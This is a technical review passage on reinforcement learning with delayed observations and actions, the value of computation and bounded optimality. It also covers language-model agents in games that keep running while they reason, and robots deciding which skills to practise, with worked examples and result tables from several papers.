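That unavoidable loss can be much larger. Suppose a state has two values, 0 and 1, and flips from one to the other with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent names a value and earns 1 if its answer matches the state when the answer takes effect, *d* steps after the observation behind it. Let *q_d* be the probability that the state then has the value the agent saw. The state matches after one more step if it matched before and did not flip, or did not match and flipped, so

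*q_d*₊₁ = 0.9 × *q_d* + 0.1 × (1 − *q_d*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *q_d*.

Starting from *q*₀ = 1, this gives *q_d* = (1 + 0.8^*d*) / 2. The agent's best policy is to name the value it last saw, which is right with probability 0.90 at a delay of 1 step, 0.76 at 3 steps and 0.55 at 10 steps. Without delay it would always be right. The pending answers do not influence the state, so adding them to the state description does not help here. The equivalence theorem guarantees that 0.55 is optimal for a delay of 10 steps, but this is still 0.45 below the success rate without delay.

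The loss occurs because the agent cannot predict how the state will change during the delay. If the state flipped at every step, the agent could count the flips and always be right, however long the delay.

Delay also makes the agent dependent on its model. An agent that sees the present state does not need to know how often the state flips, but an agent with a delay of one step does. If the true probability of a flip is 0.9 instead of 0.1, naming the last observed value succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The theorem takes the transition probabilities and the list of states as given. If something outside the model happens during the delay, the pending actions carry no information about it.

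### The size of the augmented problem

With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of *d* steps, there are |S| × |A|^*d* augmented states. A problem with 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps has 100 × 4^5 = 102,400, and doubling the delay to 10 steps gives about 105 million. A robot's states and actions are usually continuous, so its designer trains a neural network instead of filling in a table, but the network still has to learn how the pending actions combine. In Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the state consists of 376 numbers and each action of 17, so a delay of 20 steps adds 340 numbers to the input.

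Using the augmented state only where it is needed can reduce the burden. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. The actor needs the augmented state, but the critic is trained later, on records that include the state in which each action took effect, so it can learn values for the original, smaller set of states. Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), a method from 2023, does this, and most later methods use it as a baseline.

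### Predicting the present

The agent can also use the augmented state to estimate the present state, then choose as if there were no delay. To make the estimate, it starts from the last observed state and runs the pending actions through a model of the environment. If the model is perfect, this gives the exact probability distribution over possible present states, usually called the belief.

A learned model makes a small error at each step, and errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) bounds the accumulated error. If each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and the environment can magnify a difference between two states by at most a factor *L* per step, the prediction after *d* steps is off by at most (1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*d*−1)) × ε. With *L* = 1.1, this bound is about 11ε after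 8 steps and about 200ε after 32.

The paper's remedy, a network called the Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT), predicts all the missing states at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. The proof that this is better assumes a limit on the error of the direct predictions, but does not show that the error stays small as the delay grows. The evidence for that comes from experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to run or balance. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, without delay. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, DFBT scored 0.99 at a delay of 8 steps, 0.64 at 32 and 0.40 at 128. At the same delays, BPQL scored 1.07, 0.37 and 0.07, and DATS, which predicts one step at a time from a learned model, scored 0.13, 0.02 and 0.02.

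DFBT had two advantages in these tests. First, it learned to predict from recordings made in advance, including some of expert performance. When it had to learn to predict while learning to act, its scores at 32 steps fell from between 0.42 and 0.68 to about 0.1 on all three tasks tested. Second, the network's input includes the rewards earned during the delay. In a running task these rewards largely reflect speed, so they give the network information about the present that a controller with late sensors may not have. Both advantages make DFBT's lead over BPQL less impressive, though the step-by-step predictors learned from the same recordings and still did much worse.

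Prediction also takes time, which adds to the delay. In the running task HalfCheetah, DFBT needed about 4 milliseconds regardless of the delay, while D-Dreamer, which predicts step by step, needed 27 milliseconds at a delay of 128 steps.

### Merging augmented states

Different sequences of pending actions often lead to the same state. If nothing is in the way, a robot ends up in the same place whether its orders are to go left and then right or right and then left. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge two augmented states when they imply the same belief about the present. If the outcome of every action is certain, the merged problem has no more states than the original, so the 102,400 augmented states in the example above shrink to at most 100, with no loss of value.

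When outcomes are random, merging situations that produce the same present belief can lose value. For example, a controller with a delay of two steps may have last seen a coin showing heads. Its pending actions could be to toss the coin and then leave it alone, or to leave it alone and then toss it. Either way, it now believes that heads and tails are equally likely. But its next observation will reveal the result of the toss in the first case and only the old heads in the second. Merging the two cases discards the fact that the controller is about to learn something useful in the first. For random environments, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore allow merging when the beliefs are close, and give a limit on the value lost instead of guaranteeing no loss.

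The version they tested is simpler. It first trains a policy on records that pair each action with the state in which it took effect, as though there were no delay. It then trains a second policy, which receives only the augmented state, to agree with the first. They compared this version with five other methods on six MuJoCo tasks, running each method five times. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, where one step lasts 0.05 seconds and SAC without delay scored 8,608.

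| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC on the full augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| SAC with step-by-step prediction | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| VDPO (imitates a policy trained without delay) | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Merging method | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

Ignoring the delay was about as bad as acting at random. Learning directly on the augmented state, which is sufficient by the theorem, scored almost nothing at a delay of 20 steps. The merging method was best on all six tasks at that delay, but VDPO beat it on two of them at 5 and 10 steps. The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

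These losses are mostly failures to learn. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) points out that delay should in theory make no difference in MuJoCo, because its physics is deterministic. On the Ant task, the merging method with a delay of 5 steps outscored SAC without delay, by 3,852 to 3,279. No delayed agent can beat the best undelayed one, so SAC cannot have found the best policy. The benchmark also suits a method that is exact only when outcomes are certain. When Lee and colleagues added random noise equal to 10 per cent of the largest possible action, the merging method kept between 65 and 84 per cent of its score, and BPQL kept between 69 and 89 per cent. BPQL lost a smaller share of its score on three of the five tasks.

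### When the delay varies

When the delay is constant, the agent knows exactly which actions are pending, but on a wireless network the delay changes from one message to the next. The theorem has a version for random delays, and Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) likewise showed how to turn such problems into ordinary MDPs with a simpler cost structure. However, a command can still be delayed after the agent sends it, and then the agent cannot tell which of its commands have arrived.

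Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid the uncertainty by treating every delay as the longest possible one. If observations take between 1 and 20 steps to arrive, their "conservative agent" waits until each observation is exactly 20 steps old before using it. The delay is then constant, so any method for constant delays applies. Combined with BPQL, the conservative agent scored 3,727 on HalfCheetah with random delays of up to 20 steps, while DC/AC, an earlier method for random delays, scored 861.

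The paper's claim that the conversion involves no loss of performance is true only in comparison with a constant delay of the maximum length. In the flipping example, suppose that each observation independently takes 1 step to arrive nine times out of ten and 10 steps otherwise. The conservative agent is right 55 per cent of the time, while an agent that uses the newest available observation is right about 89 per cent of the time. The conservative method also needs a known maximum delay, which doesn't exist if messages can be lost.

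Wikman and colleagues instead have the agent send a table of actions in each packet, with one row for each possible delay. A small program next to the machine measures the delay when the packet arrives and picks the matching row. If the packet took three steps, for example, the program uses the third row. If the next packet is late or lost, the program continues with the later entries in that row.

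The agent still does not know which of its earlier packets are in transit, so the problem is a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden. The algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), estimates the hidden part by assuming that earlier packets had the same delay that it is now preparing for. This estimate is accurate when delays change slowly but poor when they change suddenly. Wikman and colleagues cannot guarantee that ACDA finds the best policy.

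Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five MuJoCo tasks, adding 5 per cent noise to the actions so that delay would actually hurt performance. Some of the delays came from 100,000 measurements of a WiFi connection in their university library. With those delays, ACDA scored 8,369 on HalfCheetah, against 4,159 for VDPO and 3,209 for BPQL. On Humanoid it scored 5,606, and the next best method, Dreamer, scored 2,867. In the main comparison, ACDA scored highest in 14 of 15 combinations of task and delay, but VDPO and BPQL had to act as if every delay were the longest one. When the constant-delay methods were also allowed to assume shorter delays, which were occasionally exceeded, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations. Much of its advantage in the main comparison therefore came from making its rivals assume the longest delay.

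### Adding a buffer to a finished controller

Some controllers plan several actions ahead but normally send only the first, then plan again at the next step. TD-MPC2 does this using a world model, a learned simulation of how actions change the environment. In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the trained controller unchanged and sent the whole plan to a buffer beside the motors. If the next plan was late or lost, the machine continued with the previous one.

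TD-MPC2 kept 28 per cent of its normal score when it sent single actions and 73 per cent when it sent whole plans, across random delays, bursts of delay, lost packets and packets arriving out of order. A simpler buffer that also replaced old plans with newer ones kept 72 per cent, so the details of the buffer mattered little. ACDA scored 44 per cent of TD-MPC2's normal score with these disturbances and 41 per cent without them, so it was a weaker controller on these tasks but was hardly affected by the disturbances.

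The buffer did not help with every kind of delay. On the Walker task, the average score under a constant delay of two steps was 292 with the buffer and 306 without it. At three steps, it was 84 with the buffer and 194 without it. With a constant delay, the next plan is always available but old, so there is no gap for the buffer's stored future actions to fill.

Wen and colleagues found a different fault in DreamerV3, which uses its previous action to update its estimate of the present rather than planning ahead in this way. When a command was late or lost, DreamerV3 attributed what it saw to an action that had not happened. The team had the motors report which action they actually carried out. This recovered between 13 and 19 per cent of the normal score under random delay, loss and reordering, but made almost no difference when the delay was constant. An augmented state has the same weakness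 if it lists the commands the agent issued but the machine carried out different ones.

Two corrections for delay can also interfere with each other. Wen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on Walker with a constant delay of two steps, so that it learned to allow for late commands, and then added the buffer. Its average score under delay, loss and reordering fell from 256 to 52. For a controller trained without delay, the buffer had raised the average from 327 to 603. They suggest the most plausible explanation is that the delay-trained controller and the buffer both compensated for the same delay. A designer who adds a buffer to an existing controller therefore needs to know what delays the controller was trained with.

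## Language-model agents in games that do not pause

A language model partly chooses its own delay, unlike a controller slowed by its network. It writes out its reasoning as tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers, and every token takes time. More reasoning often produces a better answer, but the situation may have changed by the time the answer arrives. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has to decide how long to deliberate.

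### The value of computation

The usual way to extend the theory is to treat each computation as an action. The value of a computation is the expected gain in utility from any better choice it leads to, minus the expected loss in utility while it runs. This resembles the value of information, except that a computation works out what follows from information the agent already has, without adding a new observation.

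Suppose that after *t* seconds of thought an answer has quality 1 − e^(−*t*/2), and that each second costs *c*. The net utility is

U(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/2) − *c* × *t*.

The agent should stop thinking when the quality gained per second falls to *c*, the utility lost per second of delay. This happens when ½ × e^(−*t*/2) = *c*, or *t* = 2 ln(1/(2*c*)). If *c* is 0.1, the agent should stop at 2 ln 5, about 3.2 seconds, with an answer of quality 0.80 and a net utility of 0.48. If *c* is 0.25, it should stop at about 1.4 seconds, with a quality of 0.50 and a net utility of 0.15. If *c* is 0.5 or more, it should act at once.

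Thinking for too long can cancel out the whole benefit of thinking. An agent that still takes 3.2 seconds when the penalty for delay has risen to 0.25 gets a net utility of almost exactly zero, the same as if it had not thought at all. At the lower penalty, ten seconds of thought gives an answer of nearly perfect quality (0.99) but a net utility just below zero.

This stopping rule works because each second of thought improves the answer less than the one before. It can fail for computations that yield nothing until they finish. If an answer of quality 0.9 arrived only after four seconds, and each second of delay subtracted 0.1, the computation would have a net value of 0.5. An agent that looked only one second ahead would never start it, because the first second would bring a loss of 0.1 and no improvement.

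Time pressure can also take the form of a deadline. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* considers a machine that has several procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If the result instead loses value at a steady rate, the machine should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

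When a deadline is unpredictable, it can be worth getting a quick answer first in case time runs out before a better one is ready. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses its best answer so far. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for going straight to the 7-second procedure.

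### Choosing how long to choose

To use the stopping formula, an agent has to know how much value it loses per second of delay and how fast its answers improve. Estimating these also takes time, so the agent would first have to decide how long to spend on the estimate, and so on without end. Even one extra level can lose more than it gains. If delay reduces value by 0.25 per second, the ideal amount of thought gains 0.15 over answering immediately, so an agent that needed more than about 0.6 seconds to work out that amount would have done better to answer immediately.

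Good's proposal to take the time and effort of deliberation into account, which he called "type II" rationality, does not avoid this difficulty. Russell and Subramanian read it as requiring an agent to carry out the best possible sequence of computations for each decision. They note that finding this sequence also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies the maximisation to programs:

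*l*_opt = the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, *M*, **E**), among all programs that machine *M* can run.

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs the program in them. V includes every loss due to slowness. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long scores badly because it loses on time.

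Comparing the programs before they run ends the regress, because no program then has to evaluate its own stopping rule while it runs. A crude rule such as "think for three seconds" can belong to the best program if any subtler rule would take more time than it saved.

A best program always exists, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were not ready to announce the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, and their proofs cover much simpler machines. The designer's search also takes time, although it is done once and its result can be used for many decisions. That result is best only for the environments the designer assumed, so a program tuned to one level of time pressure may do badly under another.

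Russell and Subramanian partly addressed the problem of unknown deadlines with a program that runs procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in turn, and keeps the best answer. Whenever an interruption comes, the longest completed run was designed for at least a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline and run on the original machine.

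### Improving a plan instead of finding the best one

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argued that agents in an open-ended world, such as planetary rovers, should not look for optimal plans. One reason is that a limited plan nearly always has a better rival. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging may be better than just delivering to the first, but delivering to the first and then recharging is better still. If a plan is rational only when no rival is better, almost no limited plan is rational.

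A plan for the agent's whole life would avoid this problem because there would be nothing to add to it, but it would be far too large. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would need instructions for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock added that reasoning about the real world never finishes, so an agent has to act on the best plan it has found so far.

He called his alternative "locally global planning". The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, M. It evaluates a proposed change, C, by its marginal expected value:

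MEV(C, M) = EV(M after the change) − EV(M).

It is rational to make the change if this is positive. For example, suppose a truck built to carry one ton has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The agent might first plan to take both at once and risk damaging the springs. If it later thinks of making two trips and has the time, it deletes the first plan and adds two new ones. This differs from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a plan that meets a preset standard. A satisficer would keep the acceptable plan even after finding a better one.

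Pollock's rule suits an agent that may have to act at any moment, because the agent always has a plan to follow. But the formula leaves out the time spent looking for changes. An agent can use it to decide whether to accept an improvement it has found, but not whether to keep looking for another, so it cannot explain why the agent in the earlier example should stop at 3.2 seconds. Bounded optimality can account for search time because it ranks programs instead of plans. The best program for a rover might well be one that keeps revising a master plan and revises less when time is short.

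### Three games on a token clock

Most tests of language-model agents freeze the environment while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the model thinks. (*Mind the Execution Gap* is a separate paper whose first author is also named Wen.) In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it makes onion soup with a scripted partner.

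The clock counts tokens, so the results do not depend on hardware speed. Depending on the setting, a game advances one step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked. The team varied difficulty separately by lengthening the shortest route across the road in Freeway, adding obstacles in Snake and extending the kitchen counter in Overcooked. In a check against real time, each token took about 0.047 seconds, so even the fastest setting allowed about three minutes per move.

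The team compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without extended reasoning, to choose one action per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to produce a sequence of actions. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Towards the end of each step, V3 read the latest game state and whatever R1 had written so far, then chose an action. Each agent played 32 times in every setting. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, over the three games at medium difficulty.

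| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because it carried out plans based on old observations. In one game of Snake, it correctly predicted that eating the nearest apple would lead to a collision, but the snake had moved on by the time the agent finished reasoning. The reactive agent had current information but did not look far enough ahead. With the clock fixed at 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 when the difficulty rose from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

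These scores do not isolate the effect of reasoning, since V3 and R1 are different models. Wen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with reasoning on or off, on the hard versions of the games. With reasoning off, it averaged 0.42 at every speed. With reasoning on, it averaged 0.81 at 32,000 tokens per step, 0.44 at 16,000, 0.06 at 8,000 and less than 0.01 at 4,000. This is good evidence that more reasoning can lower realised utility, because reasoning raised the same model's score when the game ran slowly and lowered it when the game ran fast. The comparison is imperfect because the version with reasoning also committed to several actions at a time.

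Cutting the reasoning short did not help. When the team stopped R1 after 4,000 tokens and made it act, it averaged 0.01, compared with the reactive agent's 0.39. The smooth curve in the earlier example assumes that an agent always has a usable partial answer, but R1 often had none until it finished. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts a limit on its reasoning, often exceeded the limit.

AgileThinker does not calculate whether further thought is worthwhile. R1 reasons continuously, and V3 starts at a fixed point in each step, which the designers set by trial. With 8,000 tokens per step, V3 did best with about 5,000 in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. Tuning this number is a small search by the designers for a bounded-optimal program with one adjustable part.

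AgileThinker also uses more computation than either model alone. When its two models had to share limited throughput, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. These scores were still above the reactive agent's, so the extra computation does not explain the whole advantage. But in Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent outscored AgileThinker, 0.48 to 0.42.

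### The same tasks under four clocks

A more direct way to measure the effect of delay is to keep the agent and the task the same and change only the clock. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models receive written descriptions of the game and choose among legal actions. While a model is deciding, its previous command stays in force.

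The team compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which scores a list of possible actions and took about half a second. Each model played ten test tasks per game. The averages below are scaled so that 100 means reaching that game's target.

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
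| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six, but it lost nearly all its score when they did not pause. In Snake, where its median response took 14 seconds, the snake moved about 21 squares before each command arrived. Speeding up the clock made little further difference because the model was already close to the lowest possible score.

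Delay lowered GPT-6.1-sol's score from 43.9 to 1.5. Pan and colleagues tested the model at only one level of reasoning effort, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have scored higher by thinking less. Comparing it with Jev does not settle this, because the two models differ in more than speed.

The faster version of a model sometimes did worse. StartLux, another model that scores a list of actions, has a small version that took 0.28 seconds and averaged 12.2 on the live clock, and a large version that took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.6. The two versions of Clef, a similar model, took 0.31 and 0.65 seconds and averaged 7.7 and 16.3. These results are consistent with a best response time somewhere between instant and 19 seconds.

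Pan and colleagues then moved the slow reasoning to the breaks between attempts, when it used no game time. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before starting another jump. Jev then played alone with these instructions, and the team kept a new set only if it raised the score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2.

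The slow computation takes place beforehand, as with the tables in ACAS X. The method separates fast and slow processes by design, and neither model estimates the value of thinking during play. The method also needs saved situations to practise on, which a physical machine may not have.

### Learning when to stop thinking

An agent could instead learn from experience how much to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in versions of Frogger and Snake that advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. The reward depended only on what the agent achieved in the game, so thinking for too long reduced the reward only when it led to a collision or a missed opportunity.

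The method changes ordinary training in three ways. First, the game keeps running while the model reasons. Second, each new state enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, so the model can revise its reasoning partway through. The result is something like an augmented state, with unfinished reasoning in place of pending actions. Third, the clock starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up during training.

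In Snake at 50 tokens per step, a model trained in a paused game earned 0.02 of the possible reward on the kinds of task used in training. Training in a running game raised this to 0.55, adding new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the clock raised it to 0.85. On a kind of task absent from training, the last change raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60.

Schneider and colleagues also counted the ways agents failed on an unfamiliar Frogger task, in which the frog must cross the road and return to its starting square. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in each way at 50 tokens per step.

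| Agent | Failed while still thinking | Failed through its own move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a paused game | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning cut off at every step | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained with the new method | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

The model trained in a paused game reasoned well but never acted in time. The agent whose reasoning stopped at every step always met the deadline, but it often chose badly. At 400 tokens per step, however, its win rate was 97.2 per cent, slightly higher than the new method's 94.6 per cent.

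The new method comes closest to weighing the value of thinking, because the model can act quickly in one position and think through several steps in another. Training adjusts the model's behaviour according to the reward it brings, without calculating the value of each computation. This is a search for a bounded-optimal program, with no guarantee of finding one. The evidence that the model thinks longer where doing so helps is indirect, because it comes from the pattern of errors rather than from measured thinking times in safe and dangerous positions.

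Schneider and colleagues found that agents trained to reason against a running clock matched or beat an agent that never reasoned, even at 50 tokens per step. This is compatible with the DeepSeek experiments, in which reasoning did harm. In the earlier example, as delay becomes more harmful, the best amount of thinking shrinks well before it reaches zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on did not adjust enough to the faster clock, whereas the trained agents had learned to fit their reasoning into less time.

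AgileThinker did poorly in these tests, averaging 18 per cent of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks. The result is weak evidence of how it would do with more time per step, since each step allowed at most 400 tokens and its fast model had needed thousands in Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

The training also depends on knowing the game's speed in advance. Schneider and colleagues ended training at the test speed, so the results do not show that an agent can notice a change of speed and adjust. Their gradual schedule requires a game that the designer can slow down at first, and the designer of a robot that learns in traffic would not have that control.

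## Robots that choose which skill to practise

The models in the previous section improved through training that their designers arranged. A robot working in a home or factory has idle hours in which it could improve itself, and it has to decide how to use them. Practice brings no immediate reward, but it changes how likely the robot's later actions are to succeed.

In the earlier pump example, running a worn pump was worth 15, while repairing it was worth 20 if repair always worked and 8 if it worked half the time. Suppose a robot succeeds at half its repairs and can practise. Repair is worth more than running the worn pump only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Practice that raises the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent is therefore worth nothing, because the robot should still run the worn pump. Practice that raises the rate to 100 per cent increases the value of the worn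 state from 15 to 20.

To represent this choice in an MDP, the designer can add the robot's competence, the probability that a skill succeeds when used, to the state. Practice is then an ordinary action that moves the robot to a state of higher competence. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a more general version, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. The ideal learner must then "plan through its own learning". In these terms, much of what looks like growing skill is the robot gaining information, as when it finds out which grip works on a ball while the physics of the ball and table stay the same.

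A state that contains the whole history is too large for a real robot to plan with, so practical methods keep one number per skill. The value of a round of practice is then roughly

N × (rise in the probability of success) × (value of a success) − (cost of the round),

where N is the number of tasks the robot expects to do afterwards. If the round raises the probability by 0.045, a success is worth 10 and the round costs 3, practice pays for itself only if the robot has at least seven more tasks to do.

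### Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) introduced Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate (EES), a method for choosing which skill to practise. The robot starts with a library of skills, such as picking up, placing and sweeping. Each skill has a condition for starting, a controller with adjustable settings and a test of success. Practice improves the robot's choice of settings, such as the speed of a sweep, but doesn't change the controller itself.

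A planner strings skills together to reach a goal. The probability that a plan works at the first attempt is the product of the competences of its skills:

P(plan works) = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c_n*.

This formula assumes that a skill is equally likely to succeed in every situation where it can start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true, since an awkward grip can make an object harder to place.

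The method has three steps. First, the robot estimates its present competence at each skill from its record of successes and failures. Before it has any record, it assumes an average competence of about 0.91, which leads it to try unfamiliar skills. Second, it predicts the effect of one more round of practice by assuming that the best recent improvement in the skill will happen again. This rule is crude, but in preliminary tests it did at least as well as fitting a statistical learning curve. Third, it uses each prediction to recalculate its chance of success on the tasks people have given it. It then practises the skill that would raise this chance most.

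Suppose a task needs skill A and then skill B, and the robot also has a skill C that the task does not need.

| Skill practised | Competence now | After one round | Task success after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.552 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.540 |

Without practice, the task succeeds with probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. EES therefore chooses A. A robot that practised its weakest skill, or the skill that would improve fastest, would choose C and gain nothing.

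Once the robot has chosen a skill, it has to reach a situation where it can practise it. One robot had to carry out as many as 19 other skills before it could practise sweeping toys into a bin.

Kumar and colleagues compared EES with seven alternatives in three simulated environments, running each method ten times. The alternatives included practising the weakest skill, the fastest-improving skill and randomly chosen skills. EES needed the fewest steps to reach a given success rate in all three environments. In one, the robot had to cross 25 rooms and set a dial that controlled a light. The robot also had a "jump" skill that never worked, and it wasted much of its time practising that skill when it followed the weakest-skill rule.

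They also ran EES on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one task, the robot had to put a ball on a sloping table. The ball would stay there only if the robot first placed a ring on the rough part of the surface and then put the ball inside the ring. In the other task, it had to put two toys in a bin. The team trained the robot from scratch five times on each task and tested it three times after each stage, so each entry below covers 15 attempts.

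| Skill executions during learning | Ball and ring | Two toys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 120 | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 240 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Each run took one to three hours. The runs are good evidence that a real robot can improve by practising without anyone resetting the scene, but they provide little evidence of how much the choice of skill mattered, because the team ran no other method on Spot. The robot also started with a lot of help. In simulation, removing either the hand-designed inputs or the sharing of lessons between similar skills cut success on the ball-and-ring task from 100 to about 50 per cent. In the toy task, with either one removed, the robot had not meaningfully improved after 2,000 steps.

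### When one round is not enough

EES looks only one round ahead. Suppose the robot in the example could replace A and B with a single skill, D, which has a competence of 0.20 and gains 0.15 per round of practice. After one round, D's competence would be 0.35, so the robot would still use A and B, and its chance of success would stay at 0.54. EES therefore gives practising D no value and practises A. If the robot has several rounds and A keeps gaining 0.05 per round, the robot's best chance of success is as follows:

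| Rounds of practice | All spent on A | All spent on D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.95 |

With three rounds the robot should practise A, and with four or more it should practise D, but a robot using EES would start on A in either case. EES's optimism about unfamiliar skills offers some protection against this mistake, since a robot that had never used D would at least try it. The problem arises with skills the robot has tried and found to be poor.

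A plan that needs several weak skills causes the same problem. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills, each with a competence of 0.1 that rises by 0.1 per practice episode. The first skill alone reaches a goal worth 1, and the other two together reach a goal worth 4. One episode on the first skill raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One episode on either of the others raises the value of the two-skill plan only to 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08, so the greedy robot practises the first skill and ends with a reward of 1. With 20 episodes, it could have mastered the other two and earned 4.

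Multiplying competences causes this problem. Each skill in this example improves at a steady rate, but the first episode spent on the harder plan raises the plan's value by 0.04 and the last raises it by 0.4. Early practice on a chain of weak skills therefore looks much less valuable than it is. Kumar and colleagues called their approach "perhaps overly myopic", because practising one skill can make it quicker to practise another.

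### Practice under a budget

Vats and colleagues assume that the robot knows how much practice time it will have. Their method, Deliberate Practice, predicts each skill's competence for any number of practice episodes, not just one. In the version they found most practical,

competence after *b* episodes = min(1, *p* + Δ × *b*),

where *p* is present competence and Δ is the gain per episode. The robot starts with a rough value of Δ from its designers and updates it as it practises. The method then looks for the division of the budget that gives the highest expected reward:

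maximise V(*b*₁, …, *b_n*) subject to *b*₁ + … + *b_n* ≤ B,

where *b_i* is the number of episodes spent on skill *i*, V is the value of the best policy with the resulting competences, and B is the total budget.

There are about 10^16 ways to divide 250 episodes among ten skills, and each leads to a different MDP. To avoid solving these one by one, Vats and colleagues rewrite the MDP as an optimisation problem whose unknowns are how often the robot will take each action in each state. The practice schedule and the policy are both chosen to maximise the same expected reward, so a solver can look for both at once. The problem is harder than a standard linear program because it multiplies unknown competences by unknown frequencies, but existing solvers can find the best answer and prove that it is the best. The proof that the budget is divided optimally assumes that the forecast of learning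 is correct.

The experiments used Franka Panda robot arms. In the simulated Cleanup task, the arm had to put an object in one of three drawers. The lower drawers earned more reward but were harder to learn to use. In the Breakfast task, a real robot could make toast, which required learning to start the toaster, or oatmeal, which required learning to open and close a microwave.

| Task | Practice episodes | What the robot learned to do | Reward |
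|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 100 | use the top drawer | 1 |
| Cleanup | 150 | use the middle drawer | 2 |
| Cleanup | 250 | use the bottom drawer | 4 |
| Breakfast | 30 | make toast | 1 |
| Breakfast | 60 | make oatmeal | 2 |

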